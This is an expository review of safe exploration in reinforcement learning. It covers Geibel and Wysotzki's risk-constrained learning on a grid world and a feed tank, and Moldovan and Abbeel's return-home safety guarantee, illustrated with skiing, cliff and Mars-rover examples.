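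None of these learning methods came with a bound on how far the result might fall short of the best policy. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, gives a polynomial-time approximation algorithm with such a bound for a broad class of constraints, including limits on probabilities, and proves that no efficient algorithm can offer a better guarantee unless P = NP.

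### The grid world

Geibel and Wysotzki first tried their algorithm on a six-by-six grid. The squares in the left column and bottom row are error states, 11 in all. One goal is in the top right corner, far from the errors. The other is at (2, 2), counting from the bottom left, and has an error state on two sides. The agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.79 and slips in one of the other three directions with probability 0.21. Reaching a goal earns 1 point. Entering an error state earns nothing and ends the run, so the agent has some reason to avoid errors even without a penalty. The discount factor is 0.9, and the risk limit ω = 0.13 applies to every square outside the error states.

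At ξ = 0 the agent learned to avoid the near goal from most squares. From (3, 3), for example, it set off for the distant corner. This minimum-risk policy had a mean value of 0.442 and kept the risk within the limit on every non-error square. The maximum-value policy, learned at ξ = 4, had a mean value of 0.46. It exceeded the limit on two squares, (2, 5) and (5, 2), from which it walked along a line of error states to the near goal. The search stopped at ξ = 0.64 with an intermediate policy. From (2, 5) and (5, 2) this policy turned away from the error states, but it used the near goal more often than the minimum-risk policy did. A weight of 0.64 corresponds to a penalty of about 1.6 points, a little more than the reward for reaching a goal.

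The experiment shows clearly what the algorithm does, but not how much it can increase return. The safest policy's value is already within 4% of the highest possible, so taking risks could add little.

The final policy would exceed the risk limit if the three wrong directions were equally likely. From (2, 4), it goes down two squares next to the error column. Each wrong direction would have a probability of 0.07, so the risk from (2, 4) would be about 0.145. The published results do fit if a slip picks one of all four directions, including the intended one. The risk from (2, 4) is then about 0.11, and the maximum-value policy exceeds the limit on exactly the two squares that Geibel and Wysotzki name.

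The conditions for convergence did not hold here, since the agent discounted only the return and could revisit squares. The policy still settled because the learning rate shrank towards zero, so its settling shows only that the agent stopped changing its tables. There is better evidence of convergence from a second version of the algorithm, which learned with the discounted risk and has a convergence guarantee, because it arrived at the same policy.

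### The feed tank

Li, Wendt and colleagues had posed the tank problem in 2002 as planning under a chance constraint, a condition that must hold with a given probability. The tank level must stay between 0.25 and 0.75 throughout the 16 steps with probability at least p, so ω = 1 − p. At each step the level changes by a tenth of the difference between inflow and outflow. The average inflow is 1.8 at first, falls to 0.2 in the second half of the run and ends at 1.2. The controller has to let out more than the ideal 0.8 at first to avoid an early overflow, but not so much that the level drops too low later.

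Geibel and Wysotzki end a run as soon as the level leaves its range, and give the error state a value of 0, the best possible value. They reason that one violation already breaks the constraint, so the controller might as well choose 0.8 from then on. An early overflow therefore spares the agent any further deviations and slightly improves its return, so only the risk term discourages it.

Li and colleagues calculated a schedule of 16 outflows in advance, a method known as open-loop control. They needed linear equations for the tank and normally distributed inflows. Geibel and Wysotzki trained two kinds of agent that needed neither:

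- The closed-loop agent observes the time and the tank level at every step and can respond to them.
- The open-loop agent knows only the time and its own past outflows, so it too ends up with a fixed schedule.

The open-loop agent needs the record of its outflows because the time alone says too little about the risk. If it has let nothing out so far, for instance, the tank is probably close to overflowing. Geibel and Wysotzki trained each agent ten times and tested every resulting policy on 1,000 runs. The averages of the summed squared deviation from 0.8, where smaller is better, were as follows:

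| Controller | Observes the level | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | No | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Closed-loop agent | Yes | 0.00758 | 0.02 |
| Open-loop agent | No | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |

The closed-loop agent did best at both values of p, with a deviation 38% lower than that of Li and colleagues at p = 0.8 and 59% lower at p = 0.9. But it could also see the tank's current level, which helps a great deal in this problem because the inflows at neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.95. If the tank fills unusually fast in the first step, it will very likely continue to, and a controller that sees the level can open the outlet in time. When Geibel and Wysotzki gave the agent the two previous levels as well, it did better still at many values of ξ. Li and colleagues' method could also have used measurements, by computing a new schedule from the current level at each step.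 Geibel and Wysotzki mention this possibility but did not test it.

The learned open-loop schedule had a deviation 15% lower than that of Li and colleagues' open-loop schedule at p = 0.8, but 29% higher at p = 0.9. The learner's safest schedules were also less reliable, keeping the level in range with an average probability of 0.99, compared with 0.999 for Li and colleagues. The closed-loop agent reached 1.0, within the accuracy of the tests.

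Learning has the advantage that it still works when the equations are harder. In a second version of the task, the concentrations of two substances in the tank also had to stay within limits. The agent could influence them only indirectly, through the outflow, and they depend on the level in a nonlinear way. Each run began with a random choice of whether the plants upstream delivered a higher or a lower concentration, so the inflow concentrations no longer followed a normal distribution. The lowest risk the agent achieved was 6.2%, so it could not have met a limit of 5%, though Geibel and Wysotzki expected that an agent with more measurements could achieve a lower risk. They had no other method to compare with on this version.

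In both versions, raising ξ took the agent through a wide range of policies, from cautious ones to the constant outflow of 0.8, whereas Mihatsch and Neuneier's parameter κ had no effect on the simpler version. Performance did not vary smoothly with ξ, so Geibel and Wysotzki chose the weight with the best estimated value among those whose estimated risk was within the limit, rather than simply the highest such weight. Choosing among noisy estimates favours policies whose estimates were good by luck, so a separate test of the chosen policy is essential.

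### Making errors in order to learn about them

The tanks in these experiments were simulated, and they overflowed many times while the agent learned. The agent can find out about risk only by entering error states. The risk cost is 0 until a run enters one, so a table Q̄ that starts at zero stays at zero until then, and every policy appears safe.

The agent does not learn much from a single error either. For rare errors, the standard error of an estimated risk, as a fraction of the risk itself, is about 1/√k, where k is the number of errors the agent has made. To estimate the risk of one policy to within about 10%, the agent must make roughly a hundred errors, which would be a hundred explosions for the chemical plant in Geibel and Wysotzki's motivating example. The number of errors needed is the same whether the risk is 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, although the smaller risk takes a hundred times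 as many runs.

The search for ξ causes more errors. It ends when a policy's risk exceeds ω, so unless the limit is too loose to matter, the agent has to follow a policy that breaks it. The learning rate also returns to 1 whenever ξ goes up, and at that rate the next outcome replaces the old estimate. If the robot on the ledge dashes once and happens to reach the dock, its estimate of the risk of dashing drops from 0.15 to 0. It will then keep dashing until a fall corrects the estimate.

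The limit ω applies only to the finished policy, so none of these errors count against it. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues criticised this in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), where they proposed a fallback controller for gas turbines. They counted Geibel's method among those that either assume a known model or tolerate undesirable states during exploration, and argued that such methods become standard reinforcement learning when nothing in the environment is random. That is only partly true of Geibel's method. Without randomness, a fixed policy has a risk of either 0 or 1, so any limit below 1 rules out errors entirely, and standard Q-learning avoids them only if the penalty for an error is large enough.

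In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández adapted the algorithm to continuous actions, ran it on four simulated tasks and measured how long it took to learn the risk. They gave it a head start by filling its memory with the behaviour of a controller that made no errors. When balancing a pole on a cart, an agent that considered only risk took about 6,000 of 12,000 episodes to learn it. When keeping a helicopter hovering, the agent took about 3,000 of 5,000 episodes, and crashes then became much rarer. In a business simulation, the agent went bankrupt too rarely to learn the risk.

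The last result counts most against the method, because an agent that starts out fairly safe gets too little information to become safer. The comparison is limited because García and Fernández were testing a rival method of their own and used three fixed values of ξ per task instead of the gradual search. But a search over ξ would have required more errors.

An agent may also forget its errors. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning’s Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found that agents based on deep neural networks tend to return to catastrophic states from time to time, even in toy problems, because they forget that those states exist as their policy changes. A table does not have this problem, since an entry changes only when the agent tries the same action again. The kind of neural network that Geibel and Wysotzki used for the tank could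 have it.

Geibel and Wysotzki answer that the agent can learn from simulated data, and that the designer can estimate the policy's risk afterwards. Errors in a simulator waste only computing time. The designer then needs a simulator that gets the probability of rare events right, but does not need equations that a planner could solve.

This is a demanding requirement. Suppose a controller lets the tank rise to an average level of 0.70 after the fourth step, 0.05 below the limit. If each inflow has a standard deviation of 0.05, as in the experiments, the level exceeds the limit at that step in about 0.5% of runs. If the true standard deviation is 0.07, it does so in 3.3% of runs. A designer who had trained and tested the controller in the simulator would have underestimated this risk by a factor of more than six.

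Testing the finished policy on the real process would reveal such a mistake, but it takes many runs, and each one could end in an error. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, the designer needs about 3,000 runs in a row without an error.

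## Safety as the ability to return home

Geibel and Wysotzki's agent learns how risky an action is by counting the errors that follow it. Moldovan and Abbeel wanted an agent that avoids irreversible mistakes from its first step, when it has no errors to count. They restricted it to plans that would probably leave it able to return home.

The idea comes from the way careful people learn. A novice pilot of a radio-controlled helicopter spins up the blades until the machine barely lifts off, then quickly puts it down. After a few repetitions, the pilot tries the roll, pitch and rudder controls, but keeps the helicopter low enough that it would still land safely if shut down. Someone who wants to practise driving on snow first drives slowly to a wide open space. A careful skier likewise avoids a valley without a lift.

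None of these people needs a list of possible accidents. The pilot doesn't have to know whether a bad turn would break the rotor or the tail, and the skier doesn't have to believe that anything in the valley is dangerous. Geibel and Wysotzki rely on a designer to mark the error states, but Moldovan and Abbeel's agent uses what it knows of the transition rules to work out which moves would strand it. A crash counts as unsafe because a crashed helicopter cannot fly home, so nobody has to mark it as an error state.

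An agent that can always return can also keep exploring. As Moldovan and Abbeel argue in their 2011 workshop paper, the usual guarantees hold within the part of the world that the agent can travel around freely, so it will eventually explore all of that part. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, later required a way back for a similar reason. Without one, an agent could be stuck with poor rewards forever on a "safe island", a region where nothing harmful happens but which has no safe exit.

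### The three definitions of 2011

The workshop paper proposed three definitions of safe exploration for different applications:

- The agent must stay in the connected component of its starting state, the region within which it can always get back. A crawler robot that explores an earthquake site, for instance, must not get stuck in rubble.
- The expected reward must stay above a minimum during exploration. This suits a chemical plant whose operator wants to cut costs by trying new settings, but has to keep producing and cover the plant's expenses.
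- The agent must stay within a set of states that an expert has specified as safe. Experienced helicopter pilots, for example, can give ranges of pitch, roll, position and speed within which the helicopter would land safely if control were lost.

The user sets the minimum probability that the guarantee will hold. If no policy meets that requirement, the agent ignores exploration and follows the safest policy it can find.

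All three definitions lead to a constrained MDP, but with uncertain transition probabilities and with exploration bonuses included in the total to be maximised. The same policy determines both this total and the constrained one, and Moldovan and Abbeel call this policy coupling. Any method that explores using bonuses, such as R-max, can therefore be combined with any of the three definitions.

They considered the connected component the most general of the three and developed only that one in their 2012 paper. The paper also presents versions of the other two as further options, along with a stricter requirement that the agent get home within a fixed number of steps.

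This choice makes sense because a specified safe set requires an expert to write the kind of list that the agent was supposed to make unnecessary, and a minimum expected reward can permit a disaster. If a new setting raises a plant's revenue to 120 a day with probability 0.9 and destroys the plant with probability 0.1, the expected revenue is 108, which satisfies a minimum of 100. But staying in the connected component rules out one-way trips, even when they lead to the goal. Moldovan and Abbeel assume that the agent can reach its objective and then return to the start. They expect this to be true of most interesting problems, but it isn't true of a space probe that lands on a planet for good.

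### Recall, return and δ-safety

The agent doesn't know the transition rules, but it has a belief, which is a probability distribution over the rules that might be true. Suppose a skier at a mountain hut can ski down to a valley with a lift, which is the only way back up. The skier's belief assigns probability 0.9 to a world where the lift is running and 0.1 to a world where it isn't.

The 2012 definition uses four more terms:

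- The home state s₀ is where the agent starts and must be able to return to. For the skier, this is the hut.
- The outbound policy πₒ is the one the agent explores with, such as skiing down and looking around the valley.
- The recall time T is the moment when exploration stops and the agent is due home, perhaps because a helicopter is running low on fuel. It may be random.
- The return policy πᵣ is the one the agent would then follow, such as taking the lift.

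An outbound policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

E_β E_(s₀, πₒ) [ E_(S_T, πᵣ) [ B ] ] ≥ δ

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out:

1. B is 1 if the agent ever reaches home and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected value is the probability that the return policy gets the agent home from S_T, the state it is in at the recall.
2. The middle expectation averages this probability over the states in which the recall might find the agent.
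3. The outer expectation, marked β, averages the result over the possible worlds, weighted by the agent's belief.

The agent must get home after a recall with probability at least δ. The user chooses δ, which Moldovan and Abbeel call the safety level.

They usually assume that the recall is equally likely at every step, with probability 1 − γ. Suppose this probability is 0.1 for the skier, and the recall can first come before the first move. If the skier sets off at once and stays in the valley, the probability of getting home is 1 in the world where the lift is running. In the other world it is 0.1, because the skier gets home only if the recall comes before the descent. The average is 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.91, so the policy is 0.9-safe but not 0.95-safe.

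Moldovan and Abbeel informally describe a policy as δ-safe if the agent could be stopped "at any time" and still get home with probability δ. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* also describes Moldovan and Abbeel's guarantee as holding at every time step. Their formula is weaker, because it averages over the times at which the agent might be recalled. A skier who waits at the hut for 15 steps and then skis off a cliff has a safety of 0.81, since the recall usually comes before the jump. An agent that makes a new plan after every step, as theirs does, avoids this problem, because when the jump is due, the plan to jump at once has a safety of only 0.1.

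A safety level for one outing also does not carry over to a long series of outings. At δ = 0.98, an agent that takes the full 2% risk of not returning each time has about an even chance of being stranded by its 35th outing. Roderick and colleagues warn that a high probability of safety at each step does not mean safety over a whole run, and their own guarantee covers the whole run. The difference matters most for a machine that nobody can restart. Moldovan's Berkeley thesis, *Safety, Risk Awareness and Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that performance then depends on a single run rather than an average over many.

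### Why certainty is too strict

Setting δ to 1 stops these small dangers from adding up. In 2011, Moldovan and Abbeel did this in a simulated grid world where the outcome of a move depended only on the terrain, so the agent could guarantee its return once it had seen enough of the map.

Machines are rarely so predictable. Moldovan and Abbeel note that an unlucky sequence of events typically has a very small chance of breaking the system. If a helicopter's engine fails on one flight in a million, no flight is 1-safe, so the helicopter has to stay on the ground, where it is perfectly safe but learns nothing about flying.

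An agent that can stay at home always has at least one permitted policy, because staying there satisfies any safety level, unlike an agent under a risk limit, which may have none. If the user sets the required safety level too high, the returning agent will never leave home.

### Why states and actions have no safety of their own

It might seem simpler to mark certain states or actions as unsafe and forbid them. Moldovan and Abbeel reject this with a small example. From the home state S, action a takes the agent to state B with probability 0.8 and into a trap with probability 0.2. At B, the agent has three options:

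- Action b takes it back to S.
- Action a takes it to a side state F, from which b takes it back to B.
- Action c leaves it at B with probability 0.9 and sends it into the trap with probability 0.1.

The agent can get home from both B and F, so once it has reached B it can move between them for as long as it likes without further danger. Each use of c, however, adds to the risk:

| What the agent does after reaching B | Probability of getting home after a late recall |
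|---|---|
| Moves between B and F | 0.80 |
| Tries c once, then moves between B and F | 0.72 |
| Tries c twice, then moves between B and F | 0.65 |
| Tries c on every step | Close to 0 |

The 0.8-safe policy in the first row and the unsafe policy in the last both begin with action a at S and pass through B, so neither that action nor that state is safe or unsafe by itself. The number of visits also matters. At a safety level of 0.7, the agent may try c once but not twice, although it is the same action in the same state. Moldovan and Abbeel conclude that safety is a property of policies. They use the example to question methods that define safety by regions of the state space, such as those proposed for linear systems by Gillula and Tomlin and by Aswani and Bouffard.

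The argument depends on accepting some probability of failure. If an agent in a known world must be certain of returning, the number of visits no longer matters, because it will return every time. Safety can then be a property of individual actions in individual states. Roderick and colleagues define it this way, counting an action as safe only if some policy is certain to lead back afterwards without any dangerous action. By their standard, the moves between B and F and the move back to S are safe, but the first move out of S is not, so an agent that starts at S never gets to make the safe moves.

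### One return policy for all possible worlds

The definition requires the agent to have a single return policy, and it averages the probability of getting home over all the worlds the agent believes possible. Moldovan and Abbeel show with an example that it would not be enough to require only that every likely world contain some way back. The agent in their example can go from S to B, and there are two equally likely worlds. In one, the way back leads through state U, and in the other, through L. The agent knows that a way back exists, but it doesn't know which one to take.

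If the wrong choice strands the agent, its chance of getting home is 0.5. The move to B would get a perfect score under the weaker requirement, because each world has a return policy that works. But an agent at B cannot choose a different policy for each world unless it can tell which world it is in. A sign at B showing the right way would make the move safe.

Another shortcut is to replace the belief with a single average world, in which every transition has its average probability. This makes planning much easier, but it can make an unsafe policy look safe, as Moldovan and Abbeel show with a three-state example.

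A ski lift illustrates the mistake. Suppose the skier now thinks it equally likely that the lift always works and that it never does. The average world replaces this uncertainty with a lift that works at random, with probability 0.5 on each attempt. In that world, a skier who tries ten times gets up the mountain with probability 0.999, and one who keeps trying is certain to succeed. But the skier's real chance is 0.5 however many attempts they make, because a lift that fails the first time will fail every time.

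Moldovan and Abbeel criticize two earlier methods for safe exploration, including the gas-turbine method of Hans and colleagues, for basing safety on the best estimate of the transition probabilities and ignoring how uncertain that estimate is.

### Detours and second looks

An action that the agent cannot undo directly may still be safe. In the 2011 grid world, every square has a height from 1 to 5, and the agent can go down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time. If it drops from height 4 to height 2, it cannot climb straight back, but it can return through a square of height 3 if one connects the two. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require actions to be "eventually reversible, but not necessarily immediately reversible". A rule that allowed only immediately reversible moves would prevent many harmless descents.

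The workshop paper checks whether the agent can return to the square it has just left, while the 2012 definition requires that it can return to its home state. In a deterministic world the two conditions are equivalent, because an agent that can get home can then repeat its original route to the square.

The agent's judgment of whether a move is safe can also change as it learns more, even though the terrain stays the same. When the agent enters a square, it sees the heights of all the surrounding squares. In one of the grid worlds in the 2012 paper, the agent at first treats moving to the square to the south-east as unsafe because it knows of no path back from it. After seeing more of the map, it finds that the move is safe.

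In another of these grid worlds, an agent that moves east must return across a square whose height it has not seen. All five heights are equally likely, and only one would block the path, so the move is safe with probability 0.8. An agent with a safety level of 0.9 should not move east yet. If it first sees the square from somewhere else, the probability becomes 1 in four cases out of five and 0 in the fifth.

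The definition doesn't allow for such discoveries in advance. A policy in Moldovan and Abbeel's notation depends only on the agent's current state, so it cannot include an instruction such as "look at the lift, then decide". The agent can still do this because it updates its belief and plans again after every step. Suppose there is a viewpoint halfway down the slope, from which the skier can see whether the lift is running and can still walk back up. Skiing all the way down is safe with a probability of only about 0.9, but skiing to the viewpoint is completely safe, and the skier can make a new plan there after seeing the lift.

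This works only if the agent can learn about a place before going there. If observing one place gave it no information about others, it would have to go down a cliff to learn whether the cliff was too steep to climb back up. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore allow beliefs in which the unknown properties of different states are correlated, so that the agent can make an informed guess about unseen ground from the ground nearby. They consider such correlations usually necessary for safe exploration, although many researchers assume independence because it makes planning easier.

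### Why checking for a way back is hard

To judge a single outing, the agent has to find the return policy that works best across all the worlds in its belief. This is easy for two worlds, but 20 unknown yes-or-no facts produce more than a million. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also give fast solutions to a large family of difficult problems. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

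Their proof uses a logic puzzle called 3SAT. The puzzle has some variables, each of which can be true or false, and a list of clauses that each join three statements with "or". The task is to decide whether the variables can be set so that every clause is true. A small example is

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (A or not B or C)

Setting A and B to true satisfies all three clauses, whatever C is. With three variables, one can try all eight settings, but each added variable doubles the number of settings, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every large puzzle.

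Moldovan and Abbeel turn any such puzzle into a journey:

1. The agent's home is a state D, from which it can move to a state S.
2. The way back from S to D passes through the clauses one after another. Each clause has three states, one for each of its statements, and the agent chooses one of them.
3. The agent can move on from a state only if the statement there is true. Otherwise it is stuck.
4. The agent doesn't know which variables are true, and its belief gives every setting the same probability.

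Suppose the agent goes to S and waits there for the recall. To get home, it must choose one true statement from each clause. In the example, it could choose B, then B again, then A. This route works in the quarter of worlds where A and B are both true, and no other route works in more. A route that uses A in the first clause and "not A" in the second never works.

If the puzzle has a solution, each clause contains a statement that the solution makes true, and these statements form a route home that works in at least one world, so the agent has some chance of returning. If the puzzle has no solution, every possible route contains a contradiction and the agent can never get home. A fast test of whether the outing is δ-safe, for a small enough δ, would therefore solve 3SAT quickly.

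The proof establishes slightly less than the theorem. According to the theorem, it is hard to decide whether any δ-safe policy exists. But the agent in the proof can stay at D, which is safe at every level, so a δ-safe policy always exists. The proof shows that it is hard to judge whether one particular outing is safe, which is the problem an exploring agent faces.

The proof also uses a very low safety level δ. With 20 variables, the best route may work in only one world in a million, and nobody would choose a level that low. Adding a shortcut home that is open with probability 0.9 adapts the construction to higher levels, but the agent then has to tell a safety of exactly 0.9 from one of 0.9000001. So the proof rules out a fast exact test (unless P = NP), but not a fast test that sometimes rejects a safe outing and never accepts an unsafe one. Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm relies on a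 test of this kind.

The difficulty comes from the agent's uncertainty about the world, not from the safety constraint. Moldovan and Abbeel reported in 2011 that policy coupling is NP-hard when the transition probabilities are uncertain, even if the rewards are known. When the agent knows the transition probabilities, the problem becomes a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently.

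## Exploring under a return guarantee: the algorithm of Moldovan and Abbeel and its tests

Testing exactly whether an outing is δ-safe is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter but faster test. Their algorithm calculates a lower bound on the agent's chance of getting home and permits an outing only if this bound is at least δ. The agent may therefore miss some δ-safe outings. Moldovan and Abbeel accept this because exploration bonuses only approximate the solutions of other NP-hard problems, so an agent that follows them would not explore in the fewest possible steps anyway.

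### Replacing the belief with one corrected model

Planning in the average world, where every transition has its average probability, is fast but can make an unsafe outing look safe, as in the ski lift example. Moldovan and Abbeel still plan in the average world, but they add a correction, σ, that lowers the reward of every action whose effects the agent is unsure about.

Let P(s′) be the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. The agent doesn't know P(s′), but it can compute the average E[P(s′)] over its belief. The correction is

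σ(s, a) = Σ E[ min(0, P(s′) − E[P(s′)]) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. It is zero or negative, because each term counts only the worlds in which P(s′) is below its average.

Moldovan and Abbeel's Theorem 2 applies when the expected total reward lies between 0 and 1 in every possible world, as a chance of getting home always does. Under that condition, the total in the average world, with σ added to each reward, is never higher than the true average over the belief. The proof takes four steps:

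1. Let V(s′) be the chance of getting home from s′ under some policy. Like P(s′), it differs from world to world. The true answer depends on the average of the product P(s′) · V(s′), but the average world multiplies the two averages instead. The difference is E[ (P(s′) − E[P(s′)]) · V(s′) ].
2. Adding this difference to the reward, for every next state, would make the average world give exactly the right answer.
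3. The agent cannot compute the difference beforehand, because V(s′) depends on a policy that it has yet to choose. But V(s′) is a probability, so it lies between 0 and 1.
4. In worlds where P(s′) is above its average, the product in step 1 is at least 0. In worlds where P(s′) is below its average, the product is lowest when V(s′) is 1, and it then equals P(s′) − E[P(s′)]. Using σ in place of the exact difference can therefore only lower the result.

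In their workshop paper, Moldovan and Abbeel had also tried to find the exact correction iteratively. They started with a policy, computed its correction, found the best policy under that correction, and repeated. This worked on some simple problems, but in general it can oscillate among policies that may be arbitrarily bad. Limiting how much the policy can change in each round makes the process converge eventually, but only to a local optimum and after a number of rounds that is hard to control. The bound avoids these problems because σ does not depend on the policy.

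In 2005, Nilim and El Ghaoui dealt with uncertain transition probabilities by planning against an adversary who picks them, but Moldovan and Abbeel saw no way to use that method to limit danger while maximising something else. A 2007 method by Delage and Mannor gives accurate guarantees only when the uncertainty is small.

### One doubtful climb

Suppose an agent stands below a cliff with its home at the top. The agent believes with probability 0.8 that the cliff is low enough to climb. If it is, every attempt succeeds, and if it isn't, every attempt leaves the agent where it was. The true chance of getting home is 0.8.

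In the average world, the agent can keep trying until it succeeds, so it gets home with probability 1.

To find σ, consider the two possible next states:

- The probability of reaching home is 1 in the good world and 0 in the bad one, with an average of 0.8. It is below its average only in the bad world, by 0.8, and that world has probability 0.2. The term is −0.2 · 0.8 = −0.16.
- The probability of staying put is 0 in the good world and 1 in the bad one, with an average of 0.2. It is below its average only in the good world, by 0.2, and that world has probability 0.8. The term is −0.8 · 0.2 = −0.16.

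So σ = −0.32. If v is the computed chance of getting home from below the cliff, then

v = 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · v − 0.32

which gives v = 0.6. The agent overestimates its probability of failure by a factor of two, at 0.4 instead of 0.2.

Half of σ is unnecessary here. The theorem allows for the value of each next state to vary between worlds, but an agent that has reached home is home in every world, so the exact correction for that state is 0, not −0.16. The total correction is then −0.16 instead of −0.32, and the equation gives the true value of 0.8. Moldovan and Abbeel noticed in their experiments that σ was twice as large as it needed to be, but kept it.

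When a climb is possible with probability q, the same calculation gives a bound of 2q − 1:

| Probability that the climb is possible | Average world | Bound with σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 |

Below 0.5 the bound is negative, and the agent plans as if the climb did not exist. The bound also gets looser when the way home includes several doubtful climbs. With two independent climbs at 0.8 each, the true chance of returning is 0.64, but the bound is 0.2 because each climb subtracts 0.4.

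The correction reflects only what the agent doesn't know, not randomness in the world. If the agent knew that loose rock gives each attempt a 20% chance of failing, regardless of earlier attempts, then P would be 0.8 in every world and σ would be 0. The computed chance of getting home would be 1, which is correct because the agent can keep trying.

The shorter version of Moldovan and Abbeel's paper, in the conference proceedings, misprints "min" as "max" in Theorem 2. With "max", σ would be +0.32 and the chance of getting home would be 1.4. The algorithm in the same version has "min".

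### Planning the return, then the outing

The agent makes a new plan before every move. It first records what it can see and updates its belief, the exploration bonuses and σ. It then plans in two steps.

The agent first finds the best return policy by solving an ordinary MDP in which reaching home gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, while every action on the way subtracts σ. The solution gives each state s a value v(s), the lower bound on the chance of getting home from there. The return policy affects the rest of the problem only through v, and a higher v makes the safety condition easier to meet, so the agent can choose this policy before choosing where to explore.

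In the second step, the agent finds the policy that earns the most reward and exploration bonus while satisfying

E[ Σ γᵗ · ( (1 − γ) · v(Sₜ) + γ · σ(Sₜ, Aₜ) ) ] ≥ δ

where Sₜ and Aₜ are the state and action at step t in the average world. The recall comes at step t with probability γᵗ(1 − γ), and v(Sₜ) bounds the chance of getting home if it does. The second term applies Theorem 2 again, because the agent may also be unsure where its outward moves will take it.

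Suppose the agent on top of the cliff is considering going down and staying down. With γ = 0.99, as in the grid worlds, the recall comes before the first move with probability 0.01. The bound is 0.01 · 1 + 0.99 · 0.6 = 0.604, and the true safety is 0.802. The algorithm permits the outing at δ = 0.6 but not at δ = 0.7.

The second step is a constrained MDP, which Moldovan and Abbeel solve by linear programming. The unknowns are n(s, a), the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The total reward and the safety condition are both weighted sums of these unknowns. Further equations ensure that the agent leaves each state as often as it enters it, allowing for the start and the discount. The solution gives the policy, since the probability of taking a in s is n(s, a) divided by the sum of n over all actions in s.

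Such a policy often chooses at random, as the policies under a risk limit did on the ledge. With a safety level of δ = 0.8, for example, the agent on the cliff could meet the condition by going down only some of the time. Moldovan and Abbeel found that following these policies literally sometimes produced random walks, which explored inefficiently. Their agent instead takes the safest action to which the policy gives a positive probability. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the policy's safety is an average over those actions, and the safest of them is at least as safe as the average. In the cliff example, the agent would stay at the top.

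After the move, the agent discards the plan and starts again with its new observations. It stops when no exploration bonus remains.

### Cliffs on random maps

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the algorithm on the grid worlds with cliffs from the previous section. Because the agent can see the squares around it, they gave it a modified R-max bonus, proportional to the number of unseen squares that a move would reveal. They compared it with an agent that used the same bonus without a safety condition.

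In the first world, the agent with the safety condition avoided an irreversible descent to the south-west and uncovered the whole map, while the unconstrained agent got stuck before it had seen everything. In the second world, the unconstrained agent's second move happened to be safe, but its third was not, and it got stuck again.

In the third world, the doubtful way back is open with probability 0.8. An agent with δ = 1 didn't take the risk, even though the bonuses were much higher on the other side. It moved east only when Moldovan and Abbeel lowered the safety level to 0.6, which matches the bound for a single doubtful climb. A user who wants the agent to accept a 20% chance of being stranded therefore has to set a level that appears to allow 40%.

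Moldovan and Abbeel also ran the explorers on randomly generated maps, since three examples could be hand-picked. They turned a fraction of the squares into walls, which left fewer ways back. They used 1,000 maps of 10 × 10 squares, 500 of 20 × 20, 100 of 30 × 30 and 20 of 40 × 40, and recorded the fraction of each map that the explorers uncovered. They compared their algorithm with the modified R-max, the original R-max and near-Bayesian exploration, a bonus method by Kolter and Ng. The last two behaved identically, because a single visit to a square reveals everything about the moves out of it.

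The safety condition increased the fraction of squares explored. Moldovan and Abbeel call this somewhat counterintuitive, since a constraint normally makes an objective harder to maximise. It happens because the unconstrained agent plans as if it could keep exploring wherever it ends up. If a one-way descent reveals five new squares and a reversible move reveals three, this agent chooses the descent and may lose access to the rest of the map. The safety condition prevents such descents. The evidence is weakest for the largest maps, where each quartile of the results is based on only five maps.

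Moldovan and Abbeel compared their algorithm only with agents that ignored safety. They did not include an agent with a simple cautious rule, such as never going down a cliff that it couldn't climb straight back up. The results show that some protection against traps helps exploration a great deal, but they don't show how much of the gain requires the full algorithm.

### A rover on simulated Martian terrain

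The second experiment simulated a rover modelled on the Mars Science Laboratory, the mission that carried Curiosity. A signal takes 16.6 minutes to reach such a rover, and Moldovan and Abbeel estimated that the rover could drive about 20 metres in that time, so it has to navigate on its own. They divided an area of 2 km by 1 km into 5,000 20-metre squares. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of no more than 5 degrees without slipping. Over 20 metres, it could therefore drop up to 20 metres but climb no more than 1.75, so it could easily enter craters that it couldn't leave.

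Moldovan and Abbeel used satellite images of the area, which give heights accurate to about a quarter of a metre, to set the average and spread of the rover's initial belief about the height of each square. The rover's own cameras were much more precise, and in the simulation a measurement from 20 metres away had a standard error of about 2 centimetres.

A belief of this kind lets the rover use heights to calculate its chance of getting home. Suppose the map puts the next square 1 metre higher, and the error of the satellite heights is the only uncertainty. The real difference exceeds 1.75 metres with a probability of about 1.7%, so the climb is possible with probability 0.983. The bound is 0.966, which is below δ for a rover with δ = 0.98, so that rover won't rely on this climb as its only way back until it has measured it from closer range.

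Because the belief gives every height some probability, the rover could never be completely certain of a climb, and exploring at δ = 1 was impossible. Moldovan and Abbeel ran the simulation for 15,000 steps at three lower safety levels and once without a safety condition. They measured success by how much the entropy of the height map fell. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty, so a larger reduction means that the rover learned more. The planning times are averages per move:

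| Explorer | Entropy reduction | Planning time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 ± 1.47 |
| δ = 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 ± 7.14 |
| δ = 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 ± 3.19 |
| No safety condition | 3,214 | 1.62 ± 0.26 |

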